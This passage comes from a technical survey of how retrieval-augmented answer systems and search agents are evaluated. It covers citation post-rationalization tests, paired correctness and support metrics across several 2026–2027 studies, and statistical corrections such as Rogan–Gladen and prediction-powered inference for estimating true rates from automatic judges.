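In the main test, they planted the phrase in a retrieved passage that the original answer had not cited. On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 citations moved to that passage (14.0%, interval 10.4% to 17.8%). The control rate was zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original input and the model always gives the same output for the same input, so it again does not cite the passage. On three other question sets, between 2.9% and 14.8% of citations moved.

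The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted the phrase in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. They first counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. Without the phrase, the model cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen only passages that it already cited. With the phrase, it cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time. Planting the phrase had therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, but without the control, the high rates would have looked like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization.

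This control shows that the finding was false, but not that post-rationalization was absent, because with a control rate of 100% the difference could not have been positive. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the effect was 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only one set had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the particular statement, so their 55% figure does not necessarily have the same flaw.

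Part of the gap between 57% and 14% arises because Khan and Bhuyan included cases in which the original statement did not reappear, which lowers their rate. But even if the earlier study had included such cases and none had produced a moved citation, its 57% would fall only to between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the model, the prompt and how the phrase was chosen.

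A citation can move even if the model used the original source for its answer. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article and then chosen the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan raise another possibility. The model may have been following its instructions to answer only from the numbered passages, because the edited cartoon passage did contain the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not read the flagged cases to see how often this explanation fits. Their test shows that a few words can determine the citation. To find out whether the answer came from the Ledger article, a tester would have to change the actor's name in that article.

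### Placing a page and delivering a passage

Pagadala and colleagues varied whether the decisive passage reached the model, rather than what the passage contained as in the tests so far. They tested two search agents, Qwen3.5 on 25 questions and Nemotron on 26, using questions that each agent had answered incorrectly without evidence. Each agent attempted its questions both with and without its earlier wrong answer in the conversation. One condition was the gold-page placement described earlier, where the agent still had to open the page. In two others, the researchers put either a decisive or a neutral passage directly into the agent's instructions. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

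| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page placed first, compared with unaided search | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Decisive passage delivered, compared with gold page placed first | +34.7 (16.3 to 53.2) | +18.0 (0.0 to 36.5) |
| Decisive passage delivered, compared with neutral passage delivered | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) |

Comparing decisive and neutral passages is the cleanest test, because both appear in the same place and only their content differs. In this comparison, the decisive passage improved accuracy on average, but it is unclear which correct answers depended on it, since the agents could also search and their outputs varied by chance. Placing a page differs from delivering a passage in more ways, including when the agent receives the text and how much it receives.

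Nemotron's smaller gain was due in large part to its failure to answer, and doesn't necessarily mean that it ignores evidence. In 19 of the 51 completed runs with the decisive passage, it searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing. Of the 26 answers it gave that the program could read, 21 were correct, compared with 44 of 46 for Qwen3.5. These rates leave out runs without a readable answer, so they may overstate both agents' accuracy. Still, a developer who saw only Nemotron's accuracy might try to improve how it reads passages, when the more urgent fault is that it does not stop searching.

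In a larger experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the answer. They kept the passages fixed but, in some runs, added the model's own earlier wrong answer to the conversation. Nemotron answered 73.2% of its questions correctly with the passages alone, 57.2% when the wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier reply, and 40.3% when a user insisted on it. When the user insisted, gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, and more of its lost answers became refusals than repetitions of the user's claim. The other two models lost less than four points. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation would overstate how well Nemotron, in particular, uses evidence when the conversation already contains a wrong answer.

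## Paired metrics and what their disagreement shows

Tests that change the evidence need extra runs, so a project can usually run them on only some of its answers. Keeping each score with its answer helps reviewers choose which answers to test and find the fault behind a poor score. Most published evaluations report only averages, which don't show how often an answer passed one check and failed another.

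### One row per answer

Paired metrics are two or more scores recorded for the same answers. A plain file can hold them, with one row per answer and one column per score, such as answer match, passage match, reviewed correctness and reviewed support. Each row should also identify the question, the system and the logged input so a reviewer can return to the case. The same file can be used for paired significance tests, which the next section covers.

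Cross-tabulating correctness and support sorts the answers into four cells. Let *C* be the share of answers that are correct, *S* the share that are supported, and *J* the share that are both.

| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *J* | *C* − *J* | *C* |
| Wrong | *S* − *J* | 1 − *C* − *S* + *J* | 1 − *C* |
| Total | *S* | 1 − *S* | 1 |

The joint rate, *J*, is the share of answers that are both correct and supported. *C* − *J* is the share that are correct but unsupported, and *S* − *J* is the share that are supported but wrong.

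Conditional rates divide a cell by its row or column total. *J*/*C* is the share of correct answers that are supported, which a developer needs to know whether the system's correct answers rest on evidence. *J*/*S* is the share of supported answers that are correct, which matters to users of a product that shows only answers that pass a support check.

### Why separate averages do not give the joint rate

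Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct and 70 are supported. These two averages don't determine how many answers are both correct and supported. The number could be as high as 60, if every correct answer is supported, or as low as 30, if all 30 unsupported answers are correct.

The general limits follow from the table, because no cell can be negative. *C* − *J* and *S* − *J* must be at least 0, so *J* can't exceed *C* or *S*. The cell for wrong, unsupported answers must also be at least 0, so *J* is at least *C* + *S* − 1. Together,

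max(0, *C* + *S* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*C*, *S*).

The width of this range is the smallest of *C*, *S*, 1 − *C* and 1 − *S*. If both averages are 95%, the joint rate must be between 90% and 95%. If both are 50%, it could be anything from 0% to 50%.

Multiplying *C* by *S* to get a single figure assumes that support and correctness are unrelated, which would be surprising in a system that retrieves evidence in order to answer correctly. Publishing *J* along with *C* and *S* avoids this assumption, because readers can then calculate the other three cells by subtraction.

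### A retail study of 16,800 answers

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) published the full table for a large set of answers in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*. They simulated sellers and buyers, stored the results in five database tables and three text collections, and wrote 1,680 questions about them. Ten language models answered every question using the same retrieval framework, RetailRAG.

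| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.0% (7,057) | 0.9% (148) | 42.9% (7,205) |
| Wrong | 24.7% (4,145) | 32.4% (5,450) | 57.1% (9,595) |
| Total | 66.7% (11,202) | 33.3% (5,598) | 100% (16,800) |

The totals alone allow a joint rate anywhere from 9.6% to 42.9%. If correctness and support had been unrelated, it would have been 28.6%. The observed rate was 42.0%, almost at the upper limit.

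Of the correct answers, 97.9% were supported, but only 63.0% of the supported answers were correct. If a product used this support check as a filter, 37% of the answers that passed would still be wrong.

Choi and colleagues conclude that correct answers in their test came from evidence rather than guessing or prior knowledge. This is plausible because the orders, reviews and conversations were invented for the study, so no model could have learned them in training. For the same reason, the 0.9% figure is weak evidence about test sets built on public facts, where models can recall many answers.

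The 4,145 supported but wrong answers are harder to explain. The study probably counted an answer as supported if the retrieved evidence backed up every claim in it, even if the answer didn't address the question asked. Suppose a question asks for a seller's revenue excluding refunds, and the system adds up all the orders. The resulting total may match the retrieved records and still not answer the question. If support instead required the evidence to answer the question, a wrong answer could be supported only when a source was false. That is unlikely here, because the database is a simulation and three annotators had to approve every question and its reference answer.

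In another experiment in the same study, Choi and colleagues gave RetailRAG the right evidence for every step, and it answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly, depending on the type of question. Most wrong answers therefore seem to have begun with the wrong records, which the model then reported accurately.

### Who judged support

The correctness labels in the retail table are more reliable than the support labels. Three people labeled 2,500 answers for correctness, and the main model judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed with their majority verdict almost perfectly (kappa of 0.960). The support labels came from an "independent judge" that did not see the reference answer. This judge was presumably a language model, since it labeled all 16,800 answers, but the paper does not name it or compare its verdicts with those of people.

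A lenient judge would count some unsupported answers as supported. At TREC in 2024, GPT-4o missed about 60% of the cases in which people found no support. If the retail judge missed the same share, the true number of correct but unsupported answers would be about 370 instead of 148, or 2.2% of all answers. About 95% of the correct answers would still be supported. Leniency could also explain some of the 4,145 answers judged supported but wrong.

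The ten models also average 41.0% correct in the main results but 42.9% in the cross-tabulation. The difference is about 320 answers, more than twice the number in the smallest cell, and the paper does not explain it. The cross-tabulation may use another judge's correctness labels. An error of this size would not overturn the finding that correct answers were usually supported, but it could change the exact figure of 0.9%.

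### Diagnosing an answer from four scores

Including the two automatic scores gives 16 possible patterns, and the table covers the most useful ones. It applies when the passage match is a check for the reference answer as a string in everything the search returned, and reviewers judge support from the text given to the model.

| Answer match | Passage match | Correct | Supported | Likely causes | Check |
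|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | yes | yes | No scoring error, though the model may have answered from training | Change the fact in the evidence and rerun |
| fail | pass | yes | yes | Alias missing from the reference, or a parsing error | Read the text that the scorer extracted |
| fail | fail | yes | yes | Faulty reference, or an alias that both the answer and the passage use | Look up the fact in an outside source |
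| pass | fail | yes | yes | A passage that implies the answer or words it differently | Read the passage the reviewer relied on |
| pass | pass | yes | no | Spurious string match, or a good passage dropped before the input, with the answer recalled or guessed | Read the matching passage, look for it in the logged input, then ask the question closed-book |
| pass | fail | yes | no | Recall from training, or a guess | Ask the question closed-book several times |
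| fail | pass | no | no | Misreading, a spurious string match, or a good passage dropped before the input | Check the logged input, then rerun with a supporting passage |
| fail | fail | no | no | Failed search | Supply a supporting passage and rerun |
| fail | pass or fail | no | yes | Faulty source | Compare the source with an independent one |
| pass | pass | no | yes | Reference and source with the same error, or both out of date | Look up the fact and its date in an outside source |
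| pass | pass or fail | no | no | A hedge or denial that containment accepted, or a faulty reference that matches the model's own error | Read the whole answer, then look up the fact |

In the bridge example, the answer "Nineteen thirty-one" gives the second pattern when the town history is in the input. Adding that answer as an alias fixes the score, but every system's answers then need rescoring. If the reference list had the misprint 1913, a correct answer of 1931 would give the third pattern, and no alias should be added. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by checking the outside source.

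A pattern narrows the possible causes but rarely identifies a single one. For example, an answer of 1931 gives the fifth pattern when the input contains only the flood record. A reviewer who reads the record can tell that the string match was spurious, but not where the model got the year. Running the model closed-book or changing the year in the record would help determine that.

Some causes of disagreement can easily be ruled out for many answers at once. In the retail study, a simple containment rule passed an average of 28.6% of answers, compared with 41.0% for the model judge. Choi and colleagues then normalized both texts more carefully for answers consisting of numbers, dates, names and lists. The rule passed 46.8% of these answers and the judge passed 47.3%. Better normalization therefore almost closed the gap for answers with a standard form, so free-text answers most need a reader.

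Incomplete lists of sources also cause disagreement. About 5% of the correct runs in the retail study reached the answer through a source that was not on the gold list, mainly because database columns repeated information from the text. Choi and colleagues added these sources to the list.

Faulty references are less common in a carefully filtered test set, but they do occur. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built questions from 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers and paired each reference answer with quotations that should support it. People checked 200 items and found that in 3% the quotations did not fully support the reference answer. A reviewer who always trusted the reference would blame the system for some of these faults.

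The two main explanations for a wrong answer are that the search failed to find the evidence or that the model misread it. *AuthTrace* reports an answer score alongside evidence recall, the share of the required quotations that the model's evidence covers. In three systems, 79% to 88% of the clearly wrong answers had evidence recall below 50%. This suggests that a failed search was usually the cause, but to know how much low recall matters, we would also need the share of good answers with recall below 50%.

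An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives better evidence. They increased the number of passages in a basic RAG system from five to 15. This raised evidence recall from 67.2% to 76.7% and the answer score from 54.8 to 61.4 out of 100. The answers improved even though a smaller share of the passages was relevant.

### PANINI-DR and support measured by matching

Some projects build the joint rate into their main results. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, describe a system in which several agents research parts of a question and check one another's findings. They compare it with seven other research systems that run on the same language model. Their measure, observed support, is

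Observed support = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is correct, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if a matching program can find every checkable part of the answer in the evidence that the system saved. The product is 1 only when both are 1, so the average is a joint rate. The table gives results in percent for six of the systems on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that combine facts from several articles. The last column is calculated from the other two.

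| System | Correct | Correct and found in evidence | Share of correct answers found in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 79.1 | 66.1 | 84 |
| SLEUTH | 77.2 | 55.2 | 72 |
| Open Deep Search | 76.0 | 47.6 | 63 |
| HyMem | 70.8 | 36.7 | 52 |
| Omni-Decision | 64.6 | 53.9 | 83 |
| PyRAG | 61.9 | 46.6 | 75 |

Among the eight systems, HyMem fell from fourth place on correctness to last on observed support, while Omni-Decision rose from seventh to third. On MoNaCo, a set of 1,315 questions that often ask for lists, HyMem had the best ordinary score, but PANINI-DR moved from fifth to first when the answers had to be found in the evidence.

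Part of HyMem's 34-point drop is real, because it answered 154 of the FRAMES questions without retrieving anything, but those questions can account for at most 19 of the points. The measure also depends on what each system logs. Re-TRAC saves its citations but not the text its searches returned, so its low observed support may be due to incomplete logs as much as to poor research.

Turali and colleagues checked 96 of the matching program's decisions, eight passes and eight fails for each of three systems on each of two question sets, neither of which was FRAMES. Separate human and model reviews agreed on all 96. This is good evidence that the program finds the text it is meant to find, but with only 48 passes, the true error rate among passes could still be as high as about 6%.

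The program can also find an answer's text in evidence that doesn't support the answer. It accepts a bare number anywhere in the saved evidence, so it would credit 1931 to the flood record. It can reject well-supported answers too. One FRAMES question asks how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. PANINI-DR found Rosalynn Carter's date of birth and the date of the signing, and calculated 51. The program recorded no observed support for this answer because the number 51 was not on any page PANINI-DR had opened.

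Turali and colleagues wrote a further check that replays such calculations from the retrieved facts, which raised PANINI-DR's observed support on FRAMES from 66.1% to 72.3%. The other systems don't log their calculations in a form the check can use, so the higher figure can't be compared with theirs.

A model-based audit allows a fairer comparison. One model split each answer into claims, another judged whether the saved evidence supported each claim, and the answers were rebuilt from the accepted claims and graded again. On FRAMES, PANINI-DR led SLEUTH by 1.9 points on ordinary correctness, 10.9 on observed support and 6.1 in this audit. Its advantage in supporting evidence therefore seems real, but string matching probably exaggerates it. No human checked the audit's verdicts on support, so the 6.1-point lead is also uncertain.

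### DataTrace and correct answers without inspected evidence

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) flag correct answers that lack evidence instead of scoring the supported ones. Their agents look for the cause of a fault in a company's data. In one case, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table upstream contains old exchange rates. The researchers plant each fault, so they know the cause and a path of database objects that leads to it.

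Evidence recall is the share of the objects on that path that the agent inspected. The flag applies when the agent names the right cause but its evidence recall is below 0.5. In the revenue case, the path contains three tables. An agent that names the right cause passes if it inspected all three tables and gets the flag if it inspected only one.

Seven commercial models each made 128 attempts. The table gives two of them, in percent.

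| Model | Correct | Correct with evidence | Correct without evidence | Share of correct answers without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 58.6 | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 16.4 | 3.1 | 16.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol produced flagged answers about three times as often as Gemini, only because it had more correct answers to flag. The share of correct answers that were flagged, shown in the last column, is nearly the same for both models. Gemini's share is based on only four flagged answers out of 25 correct ones, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

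Across the seven models, 75 of 431 correct answers received the flag. All 75 came from tasks in which the system reported an explicit failure, such as a build error. None of the 105 correct answers about silent errors received it. When Kwok and colleagues made the description of the failure vague and withheld the logs, both accuracy and the number of flags fell.

Some of the flagged answers, which Kwok and colleagues call lucky guesses, do have supporting evidence. An error message that names a bad column is evidence, even if it isn't on the accepted path. In the terms of the diagnostic table, these answers have support that is missing from the list of sources. The researchers acknowledge that the test accepts only one path, and they found that in seven of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a shortest route to the cause and still be flagged.

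The flag can also miss problems, because an agent that opens every object has perfect evidence recall even if it ignores what it reads. *DataTrace* reports evidence precision, the share of inspected objects that are on the path, partly to expose indiscriminate search.

### SearchAtlas and 100 disagreements

Sang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAtlas*, score the whole course of a search. Their program turns an agent's log into a graph that links each query to the later queries and parts of the answer that rely on its results. The process score adds up three standardized measures:

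- whether the evidence has the structure that the question calls for, such as a chain when each clue depends on the one before
- how many of the question's conditions the agent addressed in the searches that led to its answer
- how little the answer relied on prior knowledge that no search had confirmed

In 1,350 runs by five agents, correct answers usually scored higher than wrong ones. When a correct run and a wrong run by the same agent are picked at random, the correct one has the higher score about 84% to 86% of the time, depending on the question set. Sang and colleagues then examined 100 runs in which score and correctness disagreed. Of these, 68 had a high score and a wrong answer, and 32 had a low score and a correct answer.

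In one of the 68 cases, the agent decided early that the clues pointed to the musician Bruno Mars and kept gathering facts about him, even though some of them contradicted the question. The score was high because the agent worked through the question's conditions in an orderly way, although it had the wrong person. A high process score can accompany a wrong answer, much as models in the retail study accurately reported records that did not answer the question.

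Only a smaller group of the 32 correct runs with low scores relied on unconfirmed prior knowledge that happened to be right. In another run, the agent reached the right answer through a series of nearly identical queries, which scattered the evidence across the graph and lowered the score. A wasteful search and an unsupported answer need different repairs, so reviewers have to trace a low score back to the measure that caused it.

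The audit doesn't show how common each kind of disagreement is in general. Sang and colleagues selected the runs separately for each agent, and 32 of the 68 runs with wrong answers came from a single agent that answered only 17.8% of questions correctly. Even that agent's best-scoring runs will include many wrong answers.

The graphs also contain errors. On 100 runs that people had also mapped, the program's links had an average F1 of 0.860. Links from prior knowledge, which matter most for detecting unsupported answers, had a lower F1 of 0.758.

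### When one joint score hides the cause

A joint rate, the share of answers that are both correct and supported, is a sensible headline figure when an answer is useful only if it meets both conditions, as in medical or legal work. It also discourages guessing. But it doesn't distinguish between answers that are correct but unsupported, supported but incorrect, and neither correct nor supported.

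On FRAMES, Open Deep Search and PyRAG have nearly the same observed support, 47.6% and 46.6%, but their accuracy shows that they need different work. Open Deep Search answers 76.0% of the questions correctly, so its developers should first find out why so many correct answers can't be found in its saved evidence. PyRAG answers only 61.9% correctly but has evidence for three-quarters of those answers, so it would gain more from answering more questions correctly.

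The same problem affects scores that combine more checks, such as evidence-grounded accuracy. Adding a condition makes a pass more convincing but a fail less informative.

Changes in a joint rate over time are also hard to interpret, because the rate is the product of accuracy and the conditional support rate, which is the share of correct answers with evidence. Kwok and colleagues trained a model with rewards for inspecting the right evidence, and its joint rate rose from 24.4% to 34.7%. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the conditional support rate from 83.7% to 94.6%. The joint rate would have reached 30.7% with the gain in accuracy alone and 27.6% with the gain in evidence alone. More than half of the improvement therefore came from finding the right cause more often, even though the score was designed to reward evidence.

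## Estimating the true rate from many automatic scores and a reviewed sample

A project can usually score every answer automatically but have people review only a few hundred. Several methods combine the automatic scores with the reviewers' verdicts to estimate the true rate, which is the share of all answers that reviewers would call good if they read every one. "Good" can mean correct, supported or both, as long as the definition stays the same throughout.

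### Reviewing only the fails or only the passes

In this invented example, a rule passes 600 of 1,000 answers, so the automatic score is 60%. Reviewers read 100 passes and 100 fails, drawn at random from each group, and find that 90 of the passes and 25 of the fails are good. If the same shares hold for the unread answers, the 1,000 answers divide as follows.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
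| Rule passes | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Rule fails | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The weighted estimate of the true rate is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 64%. Pooling the reviewed answers without weighting gives 115 good out of 200, or 57.5%, which is too low because fails make up half of the reviewed sample but only 40% of all answers.

If the reviewers had read only fails, they would have corrected the 100 false fails but missed the 60 false passes, and the score would have been 70%. If they had read only passes, they would have corrected only the 60 false passes, and the score would have been 54%. However careful the reviewers are, correcting fails can only raise the score and correcting passes can only lower it.

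Reviewing only the fails does little harm with exact match, but more with containment or a lenient model judge. It does the most harm when comparing systems. If two systems both have a true rate of 64% and an automatic score of 60%, a developer who rereads only the fails of one will report 70% for that system and 60% for the other.

The interval around the weighted estimate comes from its standard error (SE), which adds up the uncertainty from the two reviewed groups:

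SE² = 0.6² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.4² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 100 = 0.000624.

The standard error is therefore 2.5 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 59% to 69%. Treating the 1,000 questions as a random sample of all the questions users might ask widens the interval slightly, to 58.7% to 69.3%.

### From sensitivity and specificity to the true rate

The table also gives the rule's sensitivity (*Se*), which is 540/640 = 0.844, and its specificity (*Sp*), which is 300/360 = 0.833. These two numbers and the true rate θ determine the automatic pass rate *p*. The rule passes a share *Se* of the good answers and a share 1 − *Sp* of the bad ones, so

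*p* = θ × *Se* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *Sp*).

In the example, this is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.600 + 0.833 − 1) / (0.844 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.64.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The correction's denominator is Youden's index, written here as *Y*, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

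Both calculations give 64%, but they use the same table, so their agreement is not an independent check. They also agree only if sensitivity is calculated from the weighted table. In the reviewed sample, the rule passed 90 of 115 good answers and failed 75 of 85 bad ones. Those raw shares, 0.783 and 0.882, would give a corrected rate of 73%. The shares are distorted because the reviewers chose answers based on whether the rule passed them, which made fails too common in the sample.

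By the first equation, this rule underestimates the true rate when more than about 52% of answers are good and overestimates it when fewer are. The same rule, with the same error rates, can therefore underestimate a good system and overestimate a poor one.

### How one rule distorts a comparison

If the rule has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems A and B, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

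*p*_A − *p*_B = *Y* × (θ_A − θ_B).

In the example, *Y* = 0.68, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.8 points. The order stays the same, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two systems. System A, from the example, has a true rate of 64% and an automatic score of 60%. System B gives good answers 70% of the time, but it writes in full sentences, so the rule accepts only 70% of its good answers. With the same specificity as for A, B's automatic score is 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.167 = 0.54, six points below A's even though B is the better system.

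### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the automatic score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Reviewers read *m* answers drawn at random, and the rule alone scores the other *n*. Let *v* be the rule's verdict on an answer and *h* the reviewer's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is

θ_PPI = (average *v* over the *n* unreviewed answers) − (average of *v* − *h* over the *m* reviewed answers).

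Suppose the reviewers had drawn 200 of the 1,000 answers at random instead of 100 from each group. A typical sample would contain 12 false passes and 20 false fails. The average of *v* − *h* would be (12 − 20)/200 = −0.04, and the estimate would be 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which in simplified form is

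Var = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + [*e* − (θ − *p*)²]/*m*,

where *e* is the share of answers on which the rule and the reviewers disagree. In the example, *e* is 0.16. The second term usually dominates, because *m* is much smaller than *n*.

PPI is unbiased even when the rule is inaccurate, and a less accurate rule only widens the interval. But the reviewed answers must be a random sample of the answers that the rule scores, and the rule must work the same way on reviewed and unreviewed answers. If a project deliberately reviews more fails than passes, it has to weight the reviewed answers, as in the original example.

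A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the rule:

θ_PPI++ = (average *h* over the reviewed answers) + λ × (the rule's pass rate on unreviewed answers − its pass rate on reviewed answers).

With λ = 0, the estimate is the reviewers' average, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. In the example, λ = 0.52 gives the smallest variance. The following table applies the published variance formulas to 200 answers randomly selected for review and 800 scored only by the rule.

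| Method | 95% margin in the example |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' average, ignoring the rule | ± 6.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 9.0 points |
| PPI | ± 6.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ± 5.4 points |

Ordinary PPI gains almost nothing from the 800 automatic scores, because this rule is wrong on 16% of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the rule. It uses the reviewed sample only to estimate error rates, ignoring the share of good answers in that sample, and then divides by *Y*, which magnifies the noise. With PPI++, the 200 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 310 reviews would without a rule.

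### What comparisons of the methods found in 2026

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples and any informative but imperfect pass-or-fail judge, PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. The weighted estimate at the start of this section matches PPI++. In simulations with 2,000 answers and a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

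They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human votes for a tenth of the comparisons and a model judge for the rest. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The judges' raw scores were far less reliable, and in several cases the intervals based on them never contained the true rate.

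PPI++ was the best of these methods, but it may not have been worth the extra work. Each estimate used only 41 to 49 human votes, and the ordinary formula applied to those votes alone gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with estimated values of *Y* between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition that a judge must meet for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human review alone, assuming unlimited automatic scores. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even then the correction helps only when the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

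The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the reviewed answers come from a different set. Suppose a new version of the system passes the rule on 700 of the 1,000 questions, and nobody has reviewed its answers. The project has only the old reviews, and the methods now disagree:

- Rogan–Gladen, with the old sensitivity and specificity, gives 79%.
- PPI, with the old correction of four points, gives 74%.
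- The weighted estimate, with the old shares of 90% and 25%, gives 70.5%.

If the rule's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, 79% is the right estimate. A better system produces fewer bad answers, so the share of good answers would rise from 90% to about 95% among passes and from 25% to about 41% among fails. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the judge's error rates fixed and varied the share of good answers in the reviewed set. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

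When few answers have been reviewed, a slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the reviewed sample. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that split the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest human labels. If the range is wrong, the estimate keeps a bias that does not shrink with more data, so the method is less attractive for a large review.

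### Prediction-powered scores for retrieval

PPI also works for retrieval scores, even though people label single passages and the score applies to a whole query. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) estimated precision at 4, the share of the top four results that are relevant, on a public set of shopping searches. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge to estimate the probability that each result was relevant, then combined these probabilities into a score for each query before correcting it.

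*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a standard error of 4.45 points with 30 human-labeled queries alone and 3.50 with 60,000 judged queries added. In the full paper, one table also gives 3.50, but another gives 4.45 for the same number of judged queries, which would mean no gain. It reports 3.67 with 3,000 judged queries, so a reduction of about a fifth is plausible but not firmly established.

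The researchers also used the method to choose among three versions of a working shopping search, with 100 queries labeled by humans and about 8,400 scored by the judge. The corrected scores separated the versions, which the raw scores had failed to do, and a later trial with real customers confirmed the order. This is encouraging, though a random guess would pick the best of three versions a third of the time. Divekar notes that nobody has yet tested the extension on scores built from single claims, which many projects use to measure support.

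### Comparing pass and fail labels on the same questions

Suppose people review the answers of systems A and B to the same 200 questions, drawn at random. Some questions are hard for both systems, and comparing the systems question by question removes much of that shared variation.

| | B good | B bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good | 118 | 10 | 128 |
| A bad | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

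B leads by 7 points, 71% to 64%. McNemar's test uses only the 34 questions on which the systems differ. If neither system were better, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor A or B. With *b* questions favoring one system and *c* the other, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual statistic as

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (14 − 1)² / 34 = 4.97.

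A value at least this large would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would raise that figure to about 13%, so accounting for the pairing turns an unclear result into fairly good evidence.

When two systems' results differ on only a few questions, the exact binomial probability is safer. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that switches to it when fewer than 25 questions differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹, about 3.9%. Lunyakin's reversed ranking came from a split of three questions to one, for which the same calculation gives 63%.

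McNemar's test can also show whether changing the prompt affects how a model uses its passages. *FutureBench* (2026) applied it to 902 items and found that all five models adopted a false answer less often with a prompt called Verify than with one called Passage-first. The paper names one comparison as its main test and calls the others exploratory. This is good practice because a project that runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if there are no real differences.

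Ranking several models involves many such tests. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for comparing all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were no longer significant. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question. A paired test might have found some of those three gaps significant.

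All of these tests can be run on any labels, correct or not. In the earlier example, the automatic verdicts give system A 60% and system B 54%, although B is better. McNemar's test on those verdicts could easily find a significant lead for A.

### Several claims from one answer

Claims from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same retrieved passages. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

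Suppose reviewers check 200 answers with five claims each and find that 80% of the 1,000 claims are supported. The ordinary formula gives a margin of ±2.5 points. If all five claims in an answer always had the same label, the sample would be equivalent to only 200 independent observations, and the margin would be ±5.5 points. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same answer, the margin would be ±3.7 points.

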